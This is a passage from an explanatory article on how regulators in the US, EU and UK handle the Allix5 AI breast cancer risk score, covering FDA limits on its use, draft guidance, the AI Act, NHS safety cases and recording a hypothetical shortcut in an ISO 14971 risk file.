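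These tests show that ordinary variation in imaging does not dominate the score, but they do not identify what does. We also don't know whether using the score saves lives, because the study used old exams and did not change anyone's care. The FDA calls the discrimination superior to that of traditional models, but it compared Allix5 with a goal drawn from other studies, so the evidence does not show how much better the software would do than those models on the same women.

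### Containing a wrong cue through limits on use

The FDA allows doctors to consider the score only after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram, so a low score should not persuade a radiologist to dismiss a suspicious lump. The device is not allowed to diagnose cancer, recommend care or be the only basis for a decision. If it relies on a wrong cue, the error should affect only later decisions about extra screening or prevention, when a doctor also considers the patient's history.

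Other limits narrow the conditions in which a cue has to work. Allix5 accepts images from only two mammography systems, both made by Hologic, and does not accept two-dimensional images that software generates from three-dimensional scans. These limits resemble the operational design domain of a driving system. They prevent the device from being used with equipment on which it hasn't been tested, but they cannot fix a shortcut.

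The order relies heavily on labels to enforce these limits. It lists only labelling and monitoring as safeguards against doctors or patients misreading the score. The software automatically sends its score to the hospital's records, so whether a radiologist sees it too early probably depends on how the hospital sets up its systems. The greater danger may be that a woman falsely reassured by a low score might skip routine screening, a risk the FDA lists.

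### The FDA's draft guidance

The order applies to one type of device. In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It covers the whole life of a device, from risk assessment and data management to validation and monitoring. The FDA wants developers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits patients similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age.

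The draft's concerns about bias also bear on shortcuts. According to MedTech Dive, they include limitations in the training data and models too closely tuned to particular features of the images. For transparency, the draft says developers should state publicly what type of model they use, how the device uses it, which patients the data came from and how they will update the model. The FDA suggests a *model card*, a short document that gathers this information. A company could provide all this information without knowing which cues its model uses.

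The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on a second-tier list for completion in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but has since moved it to the top list for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even the final version will not bind manufacturers, who can use another approach if it complies with the law. Two trade associations have objected that the draft partly repeats existing guidance, according to McCarty (2025) in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*.

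Separate guidance on updates to AI devices became final in August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes and a plan for testing them. Retraining can change which cues a model uses without changing its overall AUC, so the plan should include repeating the subgroup and reproducibility tests.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no special rules for machine learning. It requires manufacturers to manage risks, provide clinical evidence, show that software performs reliably and repeatably, and monitor devices after sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority designates to assess devices.

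The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs such approval. Developers must use sufficiently representative data, check them for biases that could affect health, and account for the setting in which people will use the system. Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and a person must be able to oversee the system.

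The Act comes closer than the Allix5 order to requiring developers to disclose cues. Its list of technical documents includes the general logic of the system and "the relevance of the different parameters". A developer would have to say something about cues if "parameters" means the factors behind a prediction, but the word could also mean a network's weights. There may be millions of weights, and a doctor would learn nothing from a description of them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, but that right does not cover a system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

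The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2, 2028. A month later it proposed that the requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would leave the matter to device law, as the Act already leaves it to vehicle law for vehicles. The 2027 date remains in force unless such a change takes effect.

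Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 regulations based on older EU law. These put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare for themselves that it complies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. The MHRA also works with companies in its AI Airlock programme to test how it should regulate particular AI products.

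The National Health Service in England has a requirement closer to the safety cases used for driving. Under DCB0129, suppliers of health software must write a clinical safety case and keep a hazard log. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the organisation that installs the software to do the same. This second safety case is a good place to deal with shortcuts, because the hospital knows things the supplier may not, such as which patients its staff send to which scanner.

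### Recording a shortcut in a risk file

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It separates a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, from the *hazardous situation* in which someone is exposed to it and from the *harm* itself. The American and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI have a guide to applying the standard to machine learning, known as AAMI TIR34971 in the United States and BS/AAMI 34971 in Britain. The guide keeps the same process and adds questions, including some about data quality, bias and excessive trust in the output.

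In the terms of ISO 14971, a shortcut fits better as part of the sequence of events that leads from a hazard to harm than as a hazard, though engineers might casually call it one. The table shows how a manufacturer might record a hypothetical shortcut in a model that predicts breast cancer risk.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An incorrect risk score |
| Sequence of events | Training hospitals used one machine mostly for high-risk women; the model learned to treat that machine's images as a sign of risk; a clinic without the machine installs the model |
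| Hazardous situation | A doctor relies on a score that is too low |
| Harm | A late diagnosis of cancer |
| Possible controls | Rebalance the training data; block images from untested machines; warn users |

The standard ranks the controls by preference. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings. They must also check whether a control creates a new risk, as erasing age from a model can.

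To estimate the risk, a manufacturer can multiply the probability of the hazardous situation, $P_1$, by the probability that it leads to harm, $P_2$. Suppose that 1 woman in 200 gets a score that is too low to trigger extra screening, and that this delays a cancer diagnosis for 1 in 100 of those women. The risk is then

$$P_1 \times P_2 = 0.005 \times 0.01 = 0.00005,$$

or 5 delayed diagnoses per 100,000 women. But if the shortcut gives 1 woman in 10 such a score at clinics without the machine, the figure there is 100 per 100,000. A single average would hide the clinics where the shortcut does most of its damage, so the file needs a separate estimate for them.

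No one can calculate $P_1$ for an undiscovered shortcut. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that cannot estimate a probability lists the possible consequences and chooses controls based on them. For an unexplained model, this favours general protections, such as limits on use, over a guessed probability.

### Is performance evidence enough?

The most serious objection to the FDA's approach is that performance evidence covers only the conditions tested. If nobody knows why a score works, nobody can predict which changes in equipment, patients or treatment will make it fail. Monitoring can reveal the failure, but slowly, because a five-year prediction takes five years to check fully. If a change to a mammography machine's software made Allix5 less accurate today, the full evidence from cancer diagnoses would not arrive until 2031.

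Outsiders also see little of the evidence for many devices. Xtalks cites a review that found only 3.6% of AI device approvals reported patients' race or ethnicity. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but doctors and hospitals could not check the unpublished evidence.

The best reply is that familiar cues have failed in the same way. Traditional breast cancer models use facts that any doctor can name, yet the FDA cites evidence that they are less accurate for Black, Asian and Hispanic women, partly because researchers developed them on mostly white populations. Knowing the cues did not prevent this problem, which was exposed by testing. If the FDA had required Clairity to name every cue, women might have been left with models the FDA considers less accurate. Allix5 also ranks Black women less accurately than white women.

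Monitoring can also begin before the cancers appear. Clairity's plan includes tracking changes to the mammography systems and statistics from each site. If a software update suddenly raised the average score at one clinic from 3% to 4.5%, the company could notice within weeks. But these checks would miss a cue whose meaning changed while the images and scores stayed the same, as with the postcode near the closed factory.

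Performance evidence seems sufficient to justify using Allix5 to offer some women extra screening, but not to withhold screening from others. Regulators could also require manufacturers to show that they had searched for shortcuts and to report what they found, without requiring them to name every cue. One tool they could use is G-AUDIT, which FDA researchers helped develop. The Allix5 order requires an analysis of relevant confounders, but not a search for any that are not already listed.

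The FDA may come to rely even more on monitoring for some products. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 on devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That exchange makes much more sense for devices whose mistakes doctors can discover within days than for predictions that take years to check.
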